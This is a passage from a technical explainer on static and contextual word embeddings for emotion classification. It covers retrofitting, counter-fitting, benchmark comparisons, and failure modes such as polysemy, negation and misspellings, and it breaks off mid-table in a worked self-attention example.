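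They then trained an LSTM to predict the label from the review. Its embedding layer started with the GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion tokens, and training adjusted those vectors along with the rest of the network. The network can therefore learn about words that are in neither lexicon. If "livid" often occurs in reviews that the lexicons label as angry because of other words, its vector moves towards those of other angry words. This produced emotion-enriched vectors for 183,000 words.

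### Adjusting finished vectors

Training new vectors requires a large body of labelled text. Other researchers instead moved the vectors they already had, using only a lexicon. Retrofitting, published by Manaal Faruqui and colleagues in 2015, represents the lexicon as a network in which each link joins two related words. As Barnes, Klinger and Schulte im Walde (2017), in *Assessing State-of-the-Art Sentiment Models on State-of-the-Art Sentiment Datasets*, set it out, the method minimises

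Σᵢ [ αᵢ |*q*ᵢ − *q̂*ᵢ|² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ |*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ|² ],

where *q̂*ᵢ is the original vector of word *i*, *q*ᵢ is its new vector, and *j* runs over the words linked to it. The first term keeps a word near its starting position and the second draws it towards its relatives. If the other words stay put, the best place for a word is a weighted average of its original vector and the vectors of its relatives.

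This formula has no term that pushes words apart, so "good" and "bad" separate only because each moves towards its own synonyms. Counter-fitting, a 2016 method, draws synonyms together and also moves antonyms apart.

Seyeditabari and colleagues adapted counter-fitting to emotions. From the NRC lexicon they took over 8,000 pairs of a word and an emotion it expresses, such as "abduction" and "sadness". They paired the same words with the opposite emotion on Plutchik's wheel, here "joy". The method adds up three penalties:

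- for each word and its emotion, 1 minus their cosine
- for each word and the opposite emotion, their cosine if it is positive, and otherwise 0
- for each word and its close neighbours in the original vectors, the change in the distance between them

If the cosine of "abduction" is 0.3 with "sadness" and 0.2 with "joy", the first two penalties are 0.7 and 0.2. Once "abduction" and "joy" are at right angles, the second penalty disappears, so the method makes opposites unrelated and does not make them point in opposite directions. These are the average cosines before and after the adjustment:

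| Words compared | word2vec | GloVe | fastText | Numberbatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy with sadness | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.23 → 0.11 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.23 → 0.10 |
| Anger with fear | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.19 → 0.04 | 0.33 → 0.12 | 0.19 → 0.05 |
| Within the same emotion | 0.45 → 0.51 | 0.38 → 0.49 | 0.44 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.57 |

The change is large, but the test is easy because many of the test words are common emotion nouns. The NRC lexicon probably contains them, so the method would have moved their vectors directly. Seyeditabari and colleagues did not test whether the new vectors improve an emotion classifier.

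### One step of Yu's refinement

Yu and colleagues used ratings of valence in place of synonyms and antonyms. For each word in the lexicon, their method finds the ten most similar words by cosine and sorts them again by how close their valence ratings are. "Good" has a rating of 7.89. "Excellent" (7.56) comes first in the new order, "great" (7.50) second, and "bad" (3.24) and "lousy" (3.14) fall to the last two places. The first word gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. The word's vector then moves to

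new *v* = (α*v* + β Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ) / (α + β Σⱼ *w*ⱼ),

where *v*ⱼ are the vectors of the similar words and *w*ⱼ their weights. Yu and colleagues set α to β in the ratio 1 to 10, so the similar words count for much more than the old vector.

For an example with three similar words, let the first number of each vector stand for what all evaluating words have in common and the second for whether the evaluation is positive:

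| Word | Vector | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 0.2) | |
| excellent | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 |
| great | (0.9, 0.5) | 1/2 |
| bad | (1, −0.2) | 1/3 |

With α = 1 and β = 10, the denominator is 1 + 10 × 1.833 = 19.33. The two numbers of the new vector for "good" are

(1 + 10 × (0.8 + 0.45 + 0.333)) / 19.33 = 0.87

(0.2 + 10 × (0.6 + 0.25 − 0.067)) / 19.33 = 0.42

The cosine similarity between "good" and "excellent" rises from 0.90 to 0.98, and the similarity between "good" and "bad" falls from 0.92 to 0.80. The program makes the same kind of adjustment for every word in the lexicon, moving "bad" towards its own best matches, and repeats this until the vectors converge.

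Every weight in the method is positive, so "bad" still pulls "good" towards itself, only more weakly than "excellent" does. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as moving a word away from those with the opposite sentiment. If the step left out "bad", the cosine of "good" and "bad" would fall to 0.72.

Refinement reduced the share of opposite-polarity words among a word's ten nearest neighbours from 24.3 to 14.4 per cent for word2vec and from 24.0 to 13.8 per cent for GloVe. Yu and colleagues then used the vectors in four kinds of network to classify sentences from film reviews. The refined vectors did better in all 16 comparisons (four networks, two sets of vectors and two versions of the task). With five grades of sentiment, Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 1.6 points, although the accuracies they list give 1.2 for word2vec and 1.4 for GloVe. With only positive and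 negative sentences, the gains were about 1.7 points for word2vec and 1.4 for GloVe. The gains are small, given that a single score on the five-grade test set of 2,210 sentences has a margin of error of about 2 points, but their consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation. The experiment tested only sentiment, not emotions such as anger or fear.

### How the repaired vectors did on emotion data

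Agrawal and colleagues compared ordinary and repaired vectors on four emotion data sets: fairy tales, blogs, the ISEAR reports and 4,664 tweets with eight emotions. They averaged the vectors of each sentence's words and trained two standard classifiers on the averages. The macro-F1 scores for one of them, a support vector machine, are as follows:

| Vectors | Fairy tales | Blogs | ISEAR | Tweets |
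|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 6 billion tokens | 0.583 | 0.555 | 0.643 | 0.581 |
| GloVe, 42 billion tokens | 0.624 | 0.609 | 0.671 | 0.614 |
| word2vec | 0.433 | 0.478 | 0.661 | 0.568 |
| Tang's sentiment-specific vectors | 0.371 | 0.363 | 0.505 | 0.444 |
| DeepMoji word vectors | 0.275 | 0.336 | 0.607 | 0.560 |
| GloVe, retrofitted | 0.110 | 0.111 | 0.559 | 0.220 |
| word2vec, retrofitted | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.472 | 0.214 |
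| Agrawal's emotion-enriched vectors | 0.661 | 0.623 | 0.679 | 0.618 |

Both sets of GloVe vectors, which had no emotion training, beat the sentiment-specific and DeepMoji vectors on every data set. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that vectors trained on tweets suit other kinds of text badly, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because GloVe also did better on the tweets. Vocabulary size and the number of dimensions probably matter as well. DeepMoji covers 50,000 words and Tang's vectors 137,000, against 1.9 million for the larger GloVe set, and Tang's vectors were designed with 50 dimensions instead of 300. The comparison also puts DeepMoji at a disadvantage, because it was built as a complete network and averaging its word vectors leaves out the LSTM layers that process the tweet.

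The retrofitted word2vec vectors had a macro-F1 of 0.098, which is so low that the experiment itself is suspect. A program that always answers "happiness" would get exactly the same score. Because 536 of the 1,290 blog sentences express happiness, it would have an F1 of 0.587 for that emotion and 0 for the other five. The classifier had apparently learned only to predict the most common label. Moving some thousands of emotion words should not have such an effect, so a fault in the set-up, such as vector values too small for the classifier's settings, is more likely than a fault in the idea of retrofitting.

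Barnes and colleagues had more success with retrofitting. They compared seven methods on six sentiment data sets, and retrofitted vectors beat plain averaged ones on four. Tang's sentiment-specific vectors gave the best results published until then on two sets of YouTube comments but did worse than word counts on hotel reviews and tweets. The best method overall was a BiLSTM that started from ordinary word2vec vectors and came first on three of the six sets.

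The emotion-enriched vectors scored highest in every column of Agrawal's comparison. Their lead over the larger GloVe set averaged only 0.016 in the table, and with the other classifier, logistic regression, it fell to 0.001 on the tweets. Moving from the smaller GloVe set to the larger one gained 0.039 on average, more than twice as much as the emotion training. A baseline that only counted words from the two lexicons scored 0.521 on the fairy tales and 0.474 on the blogs, and plain GloVe provided most of the improvement over it.

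In *Aff2Vec*, Khosla, Chhaya and Chawla (2018) used ratings of valence, arousal and dominance to build affect into word vectors. They report that these vectors did better than ordinary ones at sentiment analysis and at predicting personality and frustration.

### Does closeness matter to a classifier?

A classifier can learn to tell "happy" from "sad" even if their vectors are similar, because it multiplies each number in a vector by a weight instead of computing cosine similarities between words. Training can give large weights to the few directions in which the two words differ. The usual argument for these repairs, that a classifier will confuse the two words if their vectors are similar, leaves this out. Yu and colleagues, for example, warn that a sentence with "happy" and a sentence with "sad" may end up with similar sentence vectors.

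Suppose the vector for "happy" is (0.9, 0.4) and the vector for "sad" is (0.9, −0.4). Their cosine similarity is 0.67, a little higher than in GloVe. A joy classifier that multiplies the first number by 0 and the second by 5 gives "happy" a score of 2 and "sad" a score of −2, which the sigmoid turns into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The first number makes the vectors similar, but it doesn't affect the result because its weight is 0.

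The similarity of their vectors makes "happy" and "sad" moderately harder for a classifier to separate. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine *c* are √(2 − 2*c*) apart, so the distance is 0.85 at GloVe's cosine of 0.643 for "happy" and "sad", compared with 1.41 for vectors at right angles. To produce the same difference in score as for vectors at right angles, the classifier needs weights about 1.7 times as large. At a cosine of 0.95, they would have to be 4.5 times as large. Larger weights make the classifier somewhat more sensitive to noise, and needing them matters more when there are few training examples, because training usually penalizes large weights.

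The harder requirement is that the direction separating "happy" from "sad" should also separate words missing from the training data. In the example, subtracting "sad" from "happy" gives the direction (0, 0.8). If "delight" is (0.5, 0.6) and "grief" is (0.5, −0.5), their dot products with this direction are 0.48 and −0.4, so it separates them too. *The POLAR Framework* (2020) applied the idea to whole sets of vectors by describing each word by its position between pairs of opposites. Sentiment classifiers that used averages of the new vectors were slightly more accurate than before for both GloVe and word2vec.

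A second study, *Disentangling Latent Emotions of Word Embeddings on Complex Emotional Narratives* (2019), tested whether vectors for joy and trust words add up to something like love, as Plutchik's theory has it. Raw GloVe vectors did this poorly, and those for opposite feelings were more similar than expected. Multiplying every vector by a single matrix that a network had learned from emotional stories improved the result. Such a matrix can only stretch, shrink and mix directions present in the original vectors, so the emotional information must already have been in GloVe.

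*Guilt by Association* is the most direct test of how much closeness between vectors matters. It uses human ratings of how strongly a word conveys an emotion, for example that "party" suggests more joy than "sea". The ratings cover 9,706 pairs of a word and one of Plutchik's eight emotions. The paper compares two ways of predicting them. The first is the untrained method mentioned earlier, which takes the cosine between the vectors for a word and the name of the emotion, such as "party" and "joy". The second trains a small neural network or a support vector regression (a support vector machine that predicts numbers) on 64 per cent of the ratings for each emotion and tests it on pairs it has not seen. Each figure is the correlation between predictions and human ratings.

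| Vectors | Cosine only | Trained neural network | Trained support vector regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.254 | 0.699 | 0.672 |
| GloVe | 0.246 | 0.698 | 0.705 |
| fastText | 0.249 | 0.722 | 0.685 |
| Agrawal's emotion-enriched vectors | 0.194 | 0.554 | 0.677 |
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.322 | 0.665 | 0.630 |
| AffectVec | 0.419 | 0.695 | 0.664 |

AffectVec, released in 2020, adjusts vectors with synonyms, antonyms and sentiment labels. When vectors are compared by cosine similarity alone, it is far ahead, and counter-fitting comes second. When a model is trained on the vectors, the correlations of the ordinary ones nearly triple and the repaired ones lose their advantage. Ordinary vectors give the best result with either model. The repairs made emotional information detectable by cosine similarity, but a trained model could already find it in the ordinary vectors.

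Both models can learn curved boundaries, so this experiment alone does not prove that one straight direction per emotion is enough. Agrawal's comparison provides the missing evidence because it used logistic regression, which relies only on a weighted sum. The larger GloVe set scored between 0.564 and 0.675 on the four data sets, at most 0.042 behind the emotion-enriched vectors. Researchers now run similar tests, called probes, on large text encoders.

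This may still be consistent with the ten-point gain that Tang and colleagues found, even though they also trained a classifier on labelled tweets. Their vectors were trained using the emoticons in ten million tweets, and the word2vec vectors were not. That extra information could explain the gain even if closeness itself did no harm. The way they used the emoticons also mattered, since a classifier trained directly on the ten million tweets, with emoticons as labels, reached a macro-F1 of only 63.8 per cent on the same test.

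The closeness of word vectors matters most when there are no labels to learn from. *Guilt by Association* also classified Reddit comments into 28 categories without training, using only the cosine similarity between their words and the names of the emotions. Random guessing had an F1 of 3.6 per cent. GloVe scored 2.3, fastText 5.8 and word2vec 11.2, while the counter-fitted vectors and AffectVec both scored 16.8.

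Another experiment in the same study improved results without human labels. It used cosine similarity to pick the words that seemed most and least related to each emotion, 200 in all, and trained a model on them as if these guesses were correct. Support vector regression raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.246 to 0.386 for GloVe and from 0.249 to 0.371 for fastText. Errors in the individual guesses partly cancelled out, and the model learned the direction they had in common.

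Extending a lexicon also relies on closeness between word vectors. Copying a known word's label to its ten nearest words in GloVe would give about one in four of them the wrong polarity, or about one in seven after Yu's refinement.

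## What breaks when each word has one fixed vector

Moving "happy" away from "sad" still leaves each word with the same vector in every sentence. "Sick" has the same vector in "my dog is sick" and "that concert was sick". Such vectors cause only some of the errors made by emotion systems built on them. Other errors come from how the classifier combines the words or from the labels it learned from.

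### Several meanings in one vector

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what happens to a word with several meanings. Their example is "tie", which can be an article of clothing or a drawn match. Suppose somebody went through the training text by hand, replaced every "tie" with "tie₁" or "tie₂" according to its meaning, and trained a vector for each. Under their model of how text comes about, the vector of the undivided word is roughly a weighted average of the two,

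*v*(tie) ≈ α₁ · *v*(tie₁) + α₂ · *v*(tie₂),

where each weight is the share of occurrences that have that meaning. To test this, they picked pairs of words at random, merged each pair into one invented word and compared its vector with the prediction. For GloVe, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with 10 pairs and with 1,000 pairs, and 0.77 when they merged 30,000 pairs.

In a simplified example, the second number of a vector shows whether a word is favourable. "Sick" is (1, −0.8) when it means ill and (1, 0.8) when it is slang for excellent. If 2 per cent of its occurrences in news are slang, training on news gives about (1, −0.77). If 30 per cent of its occurrences in tweets are slang, training on tweets gives (1, −0.32). A joy classifier that multiplies the second number by 5 and applies a sigmoid then gives "sick" a probability of 0.02 with the news vector and 0.17 with the tweet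 vector. The vector for the slang meaning would give 0.98. Training on tweets reduces the error but weakens the link between "sick" and illness.

One remedy is to train a separate vector for each use of a word. Trask, Michalak and Liu (2015), in *sense2vec*, first trained ordinary word2vec vectors, in which the six words nearest to "apple" all had to do with computers and phones. When they labelled every word with its part of speech before training, the common noun "apple" moved next to "pear" and "peach". To separate the uses of "bad", they labelled each adjective in a set of film reviews with the sentiment of the review it came from.

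| Vector | Nearest words |
|---|---|
| one vector for "bad" | good, worse, lousy, stupid, horrible, awful |
| "bad" in negative reviews | terrible, horrible, awful, good, stupid |
| "bad" in positive reviews | good, wrong, funny, great, weird |

Trask and colleagues interpret the "bad" of positive reviews as sarcastic. It may also reflect phrases such as "not bad", which people write about films they like. An emotion classifier could not use these two vectors directly, because to choose between them in a new review it would need the review's sentiment, which it is supposed to predict. Trask and colleagues measured their gain in parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammar, where separate vectors for each part of speech reduced errors by more than 8 per cent on average across six languages.

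Li and Jurafsky (2015), in *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?*, found no benefit for sentiment from giving each meaning of a word its own vector. Their program created a new vector for a word whenever its context differed enough from earlier ones. To represent a word in a sentence, it either picked the vector for the most likely meaning or averaged the meaning vectors by their probability, then joined the result to the word's ordinary vector. This doubled the length from 50 numbers to 100, so the fair comparison is with ordinary vectors of 100 numbers. On sentences from film reviews, those gave 76.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.5 and 76.3 for the two versions with separate meanings. Ordinary vectors of 300 numbers gave 77.4 per cent.

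Li and Jurafsky explain that sentiment depends mostly on a few words such as "good" and "bad", whose different meanings are usually all favourable or all unfavourable. They suspect that exceptions, such as "sound" in "safe and sound" and "movie sound", are rare. The network can also distinguish some meanings itself. Giving each meaning its own vector improved a simple recurrent network's estimates of how related two sentences are, but the advantage disappeared with an LSTM, which can filter its input through gates.

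Blending is therefore a defect of static vectors, but it appears to do little harm in a classifier that reads the surrounding words. A convolutional filter two words wide can learn that "mad at" signals anger and "mad about" often signals affection. Blending may do more harm in tweets, where slang is more common than in film reviews. Emotion classification also has to separate meanings that sentiment classification does not. Mohammad gives the example of "hug", which suggests joy and affection when a mother hugs her daughter but no emotion when a pipeline hugs a border.

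### Negation and word order

Suppose the first number of a vector stands for anger and the second for sadness:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| I | (0, 0.2) |
| was | (0, 0.2) |
| not | (0, 0.1) |
| sad | (0.1, 0.8) |
| angry | (0.9, 0.2) |

"I was sad, not angry" and "I was angry, not sad" contain the same five words, so the average of their word vectors is the same. A classifier that receives only this average must give both sentences the same answer and will get at least one of them wrong, however good the word vectors are.

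Averaging also handles simple negation badly. When a linear classifier works on an average, each word adds a fixed amount to the score. Suppose "good" adds 2, "bad" adds −2, "not" adds *s*, and a positive total means a favourable text. Then "not good" comes out unfavourable only if *s* is below −2, and "not bad" comes out favourable only if *s* is above 2, so no value of *s* gets both right. Emotion detection has a further difficulty, because "I'm not angry" rules out one emotion without naming another.

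An LSTM can avoid both problems with the same word vectors. Its gates at each word depend on the hidden state left by the words before it, so training can set the "add" gate close to 0 for an emotion word that follows "not". In "I was sad, not angry", the memory then stores sadness, while in "I was angry, not sad" it stores anger.

In practice, modelling word order usually helps less than this example suggests. *Efficient Sentence Embedding using Discrete Cosine Transform* (Almarwani, Aldarmaki and Diab, 2019) describes the improvement of sequential and convolutional networks over averaging as typically mediocre. *Decoding Sentiment from Distributed Representations of Sentences* (2017) found that adding up skip-gram vectors beat a bidirectional LSTM at judging sentiment in some of the languages tested. The way a language expresses negation also seemed to affect the scores. A likely reason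 for the small gains, given in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024), is that constructions such as double negatives are rare in most test sets. On the tweets of the 2018 competition, however, the Athens team's bidirectional LSTM clearly beat averaged vectors, although some of that gain probably came from its attention layer and not from word order.

Almarwani and colleagues propose a way to keep some of the word order with little computation. Their method treats each dimension of the word vectors as a signal that runs along the sentence and describes it with a few cosine waves. The lowest-frequency wave is flat and gives the average, apart from a constant factor. The next one gives early words positive weights and late words negative ones. For five words, the weights are 0.95, 0.59, 0, −0.59 and −0.95. Multiplying the anger numbers by these weights and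 summing gives −0.86 for "I was sad, not angry" and −0.10 for "I was angry, not sad", so a classifier can distinguish the two sentences. Almarwani and colleagues report better results than averaging on classification tasks that depend on syntax.

Contextual embeddings, which change with the sentence, do not guarantee correct handling of negation either. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) tested two models that use them, BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT, on artificial sentences with negations, and both failed one of the tests. The paper's explanation matches the arithmetic above. "Not" is somewhat negative by itself, so a model can get "not good" right without using word order, but it needs word order to get "not bad" right. The paper also cites a finding that the most important word alone is enough to classify more than 60 per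 cent of the texts correctly. If word order matters in few of the training sentences, training does little to make a classifier use it, whether its vectors are fixed or contextual.

### Unseen and misspelled words

Social media posts contain many words that dictionaries don't list. Mohammad's examples include the misspelling "parlament", the creative spelling "happeee", the hashtag "#loveumom" and the abbreviation "lmao", and he notes that many such terms convey emotion. If the vector file has no entry for a word, a system can skip the word or give it a vector of zeros, a random vector, or one vector shared by all unknown words. None of these options gives the classifier any information about the word. In "so happeee today", the classifier is left with "so" and "today", which indicate almost nothing about the emotion.

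FastText instead adds up the vectors of the word's letter pieces. Counting pieces of three to six characters, with the markers at both ends, shows when this is likely to work:

| Word | Pieces | Shared with |
|---|---|---|
| furios | 18 | 10 with "furious" |
| happeee | 22 | 6 with "happy", 10 with "happen" |
| unhappy | 22 | 10 with "happy" |

The misspelling "furios" shares more than half of its pieces with "furious", so its vector should be useful. "Happeee" shares more pieces with "happen" than with "happy", although any reader would recognise the joy in it. Normalising the spelling before looking up the word would help more in that case.

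"Unhappy" shares 10 of its 22 fastText pieces with "happy", which has only 14, so the shared pieces pull the two vectors together. This does little harm to "unhappy" because the word is common and has its own whole-word vector, and training corrects the total in every context where it appears. The risk is greater for rare words with the same prefix, for which fastText has to rely on the pieces alone. The piece "<un" can move a vector in the negative direction, which works for "unlucky" and "unkind" because "un-" mostly precedes favourable words, but works less well for "unafraid". Like "not" in an average, the piece adds a fixed shift and cannot reverse a word's meaning.

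The word pieces fastText uses may contribute little. In *Emotion Detection in Twitter Social Media Using Long Short-Term Memory*, Riza and Charibaldi (2021) collected 1,304 Indonesian tweets with six emotions and expected fastText to improve on word2vec because it can handle unseen words. With an LSTM, both reached 73.15 per cent, and GloVe reached 60.10.

Several features of the experiment weaken the comparison. Before training, the researchers used a program to strip prefixes and suffixes from the Indonesian words, which removed much of the variation in word forms that fastText is designed to exploit. They also built the word2vec and fastText vectors themselves but used ready-made GloVe vectors, so GloVe's lower score may come from the text it was trained on. Finally, the tables that break down the word2vec and fastText results by emotion are identical in all 36 cells. Two separately trained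 networks are unlikely to make the same number of errors of every kind on 391 test tweets, so one table may be a copy of the other. The two did score similarly in the other settings that Riza and Charibaldi tried, at most 2.6 points apart. The margin of error on a test set of this size is about 4.4 points, so the experiment could not have revealed a small advantage for fastText.

Some words, like "can't" earlier, lack a vector only because of how the program cleaned the text, and fixing that requires no new vectors.

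### New domains, platforms and years

A word's emotional value can depend on the subject. Mudinas, Zhang and Levene (2018) note in *Bootstrap Domain-Specific Sentiment Classifiers from Unlabeled Corpora* that "small" is bad for a hotel room but good for a camcorder, and that "unexpected" is good for a film's ending but not for a car's engine. The value can also change over time, as with "terrific", which used to mean "terrifying". A vector trained on a mixture of texts blends these uses, just as it blends the meanings of "sick".

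Mudinas and colleagues found that positive and negative words form two overlapping clusters in the vector space within one domain, but that these clusters do not carry over to other domains. They measured the effect on Amazon reviews. Starting from a few typical words such as "excellent" and "bland", a classifier used word vectors to sort a general word list into a lexicon of positive and negative words. A program then used the lexicon to judge reviews of kitchen products. F1 was 0.761 with a lexicon built for kitchen products, 0.749 with one built for electronics, and 0.736 with one built for videos. A ready-made general lexicon scored 0.745. Changes in word polarity between domains therefore lowered F1 by one to three points here.

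Performance drops much more between emotion data sets. When Bostan and Klinger tested classifiers across data sets, one trained on the ISEAR reports had an F1 of 64 per cent on ISEAR, 27 per cent on tweets labelled by their hashtags, and 9 per cent on the fairy tales. One trained on the tweets reached 56 per cent on tweets and 35 per cent on ISEAR.

Static vectors cannot have caused these losses, because the classifier used only word counts. Differences in vocabulary explain some of them, since the classifier has no weight for a word that appears only in the new collection. But the similarity of two collections' vocabularies correlated only at 0.32 with how well a classifier transferred between them, so much of the loss has other causes. Differences in labeling are one such cause. Every ISEAR report describes an emotion, so a classifier trained on ISEAR gets no examples of neutral sentences,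 whereas most fairy-tale sentences have no label on which all annotators agreed.

A much larger successor to this study supports the same reading. Klinger (2026), in *The BamNLP Emotion Hub*, brought together 48 collections in English and German and expressed each result as a share of what a model trained on the target collection achieves. The median was 65 per cent when both collections contained the same kind of text and 53 per cent when they did not. Across different kinds of English text, the figures for three types of model were:

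| Model | Share of performance kept |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 51 per cent |
| XLM-R, a multilingual text encoder | 55 per cent |
| DeBERTa, an English text encoder | 57 per cent |

None of these models uses static vectors. But if replacing word counts with a modern text encoder recovers only six points, better word vectors alone are unlikely to recover much more.

Klinger also isolates the effect of the labels. One collection labels the same news headlines for both the emotions of the people in the news and those of readers. On the readers' labels, a model trained on the labels for people in the news kept only 49 per cent of the score of a model trained on the readers' labels. In the other direction, the figure was 37 per cent. Models also differed in whether they detected any emotion. On one set of headlines, a model trained on all the human-labelled collections found no emotion in 69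 per cent, while a model trained only on news found none in 1 per cent.

Predictions of valence and arousal transferred much better, keeping 86 to 90 per cent. They are scored by correlation instead of macro-F1, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that emotion categories are a large part of the problem. Training on many collections also helps. When Klinger trained a model on all collections but one, it reached 69 per cent of the score of a model trained on the left-out collection itself, compared with 54 per cent for a typical model trained on a single other collection.

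Because the vectors are fixed, they become outdated as language changes. Some new words are missing, as "covid" is from the 2014 GloVe vectors. The melting-face emoji, introduced in 2021, is missing from every older set, and fastText cannot build a vector for it from familiar letter sequences because an emoji is a single character. A program can detect a missing entry, but it is harder to notice when an existing word or emoji has gained a new use. Many younger people now put a skull after something funny, but a vector trained on older tweets may still place it near death and Halloween. Retraining the vectors on recent text corrects them, and the classifier can then learn from recent labelled examples which emotion the new use expresses.

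### Typing errors and synonyms

Adding typos to test texts or replacing words in them with synonyms generally makes emotion classifiers less accurate, even if a human reader would still give the same label. The two changes affect static vectors differently.

The earlier three-word example shows the difference. The classifier averages the sentence's word vectors and applies anger weights of 10 and −5. The other five emotions score zero.

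| Sentence | Vector of the last word | Probability of anger |
|---|---|---|
| She was furious | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.71 |
| She was livid | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.60 |
| She was furios | (0, 0) | 0.13 |

The typing error replaces the vector with zeros, and the probability falls below the one in six that pure guessing would give. The synonym changes the answer only slightly because its vector is close to the original. In general, exchanging a word with vector *x* for one with vector *x*′ in a sentence of *n* words changes the score by

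*w* · (*x*′ − *x*) / *n*,

where *w* is the weight vector. A swap reverses the decision only when this change is larger than the margin between the top two emotions. Texts with mixed feelings have small margins, so they are the easiest to tip over.

The vectors cause most of the harm from typing errors, which can be reduced by building vectors from pieces of words or by correcting the spelling. When a word is replaced with a synonym, the classifier matters more. Fine-tuning on a small data set can move the vector of "furious" but not that of "livid", and swapping the two words then has a greater effect than the original vectors would suggest.

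Some of the measured loss comes from the test itself. A program that looks for synonyms among a word's nearest vectors will sometimes pick an opposite, such as "good" for "bad". The swap changes the emotion of the text, so a classifier that changes its answer may be right, but the test counts this as an error. Even a proper synonym can alter an intensity score. "Annoyed" and "furious" both express anger, but a tweet with "annoyed" should score lower.

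### Neighbours that change between training runs

Training word2vec twice on the same text gives different vectors, because each run starts from random numbers and draws different negative samples. Most of this difference is harmless. Rotating all the word and context vectors together changes neither their dot products nor the training objective. The individual numbers in two sets of vectors are therefore not comparable. A classifier trained on one set does not work with the other, but it should do about as well after retraining on the new set.

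Changes in a word's nearest neighbours are more serious. Antoniak and Mimno, and separately Wendlandt and colleagues, showed in 2018 that these neighbours can differ considerably from one training run to the next. Trask and colleagues' figures for "bad" illustrate how this can happen. Its six nearest words had cosine similarities between 0.697 and 0.727, so shifts of 0.03 would be enough to put them in any order or let other words replace them.

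Rare words have even less data to determine their vectors. With skip-gram and a maximum window of ten, an occurrence of a word yields about eleven training pairs on average, so a word that occurs five times yields only about 55 pairs in each pass through the text. After training, its vector may still depend heavily on its random starting values.

This matters most for methods that work directly on the list of neighbours, such as extending an emotion lexicon. Mudinas and colleagues compared two ways of building a sentiment lexicon from word vectors. One passes labels from word to word through a network of neighbours. The other learns a straight boundary between a few known positive and negative words and applies it to the rest. They scored both by the chance that a positive word ranks above a negative one:

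| Vectors and lexicon | Labels passed between neighbours | Straight boundary |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 0.906 | 0.939 |
| Twitter | 0.860 | 0.895 |
| Finance | 0.916 | 0.942 |

The boundary did better in all three cases. Mudinas and colleagues explain that words between the two clusters cause errors in the method that relies on neighbours. A single boundary should also be less sensitive to retraining the vectors, because it doesn't depend on which word happens to be closest, but their experiment did not test this.

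Most emotion researchers never saw this instability, because they downloaded the same files. Everyone who uses the Google News vectors gets the same neighbours for "furious", but those neighbours come from a single training run, so repeating an experiment with the same file measures only the variation in the classifier.

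## 2018 to 2022: vectors that depend on the sentence

ELMo, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and BERT, from Google, were both released in 2018. Unlike word2vec and GloVe, which come as finished lists of vectors, they are trained networks that use the whole sentence to compute a vector for each occurrence of a word. "Sick" therefore gets one vector in "My dog was sick" and another in "That concert was sick".

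### ELMo

ELMo stands for Embeddings from Language Models. A language model is a program that predicts words from their neighbours. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained two of them together on about 30 million sentences. One reads from left to right and predicts the next word, and the other reads from right to left and predicts the previous one. Training increases the sum over all words of

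log *p*(word | words before it) + log *p*(word | words after it).

Both models start from a vector built from the word's letters, so a misspelling such as "furios" never lacks one. Two LSTM layers follow. Each word therefore ends up with three vectors: *h*₀ from its letters, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the LSTM layers, which join the hidden states of the two directions. Only *h*₁ and *h*₂ depend on the rest of the sentence. The classifier receives a weighted sum,

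ELMo = γ · (*s*₀*h*₀ + *s*₁*h*₁ + *s*₂*h*₂),

in which the three weights *s* add up to 1 and γ sets the overall size. Training on the labelled data adjusts these weights and γ, and the language models themselves stay frozen. Peters and colleagues then join the result to an ordinary word vector and feed both into the classifier, so ELMo at first supplemented static vectors and did not replace them.

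In GloVe, the nearest neighbours of "play" are mostly words about sport, such as "playing", "game" and "football". With ELMo, the "play" in a sentence about a Broadway production is closest to a "play" in another sentence about actors. Peters and colleagues also used the nearest ELMo vector to pick the dictionary meaning of words in running text. This method reached an F1 of 69.0 per cent, compared with 65.9 for always choosing the first meaning listed, so the vectors separate meanings, but far from perfectly.

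ELMo raised the accuracy of a strong network on film reviews with five grades of sentiment from 51.4 to 54.7 per cent, averaged over five runs. Kim's fine-tuned word2vec network had scored 48.0 on the same data set. The benefit was largest when labels were few. On a task that marks who did what to whom in a sentence, a network with ELMo trained on 1 per cent of the data matched the same network without ELMo trained on 10 per cent.

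### Self-attention in "That concert was sick"

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT, which uses a transformer instead of an LSTM. The main operation of a transformer is self-attention, which gives each word its own set of weights over all the words in the sentence and produces a new vector for each word. The attention layer described earlier gives each word only one weight and combines the sentence into one vector.

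The layer multiplies each word's vector *x* by three matrices of trained weights to obtain a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight of word *j* in the new vector of word *i* depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*:

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₜ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₜ / √*d*)

new *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √*d* stops the products from growing as *d* increases.

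Take the earlier vector for "sick" learned from tweets, (1, −0.32), whose second number shows how favourable the word is. Suppose its query is (2, 0) and the keys and values in "That concert was sick" are as follows:

| Word | Key | Product with the query | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| that | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.04 | (0, 0) |
| concert | (2, 1) | 4 | 0.73 | (0, 1) |
| was | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.04 | (0, 0) |
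| sick | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.18 | (0, 0) |

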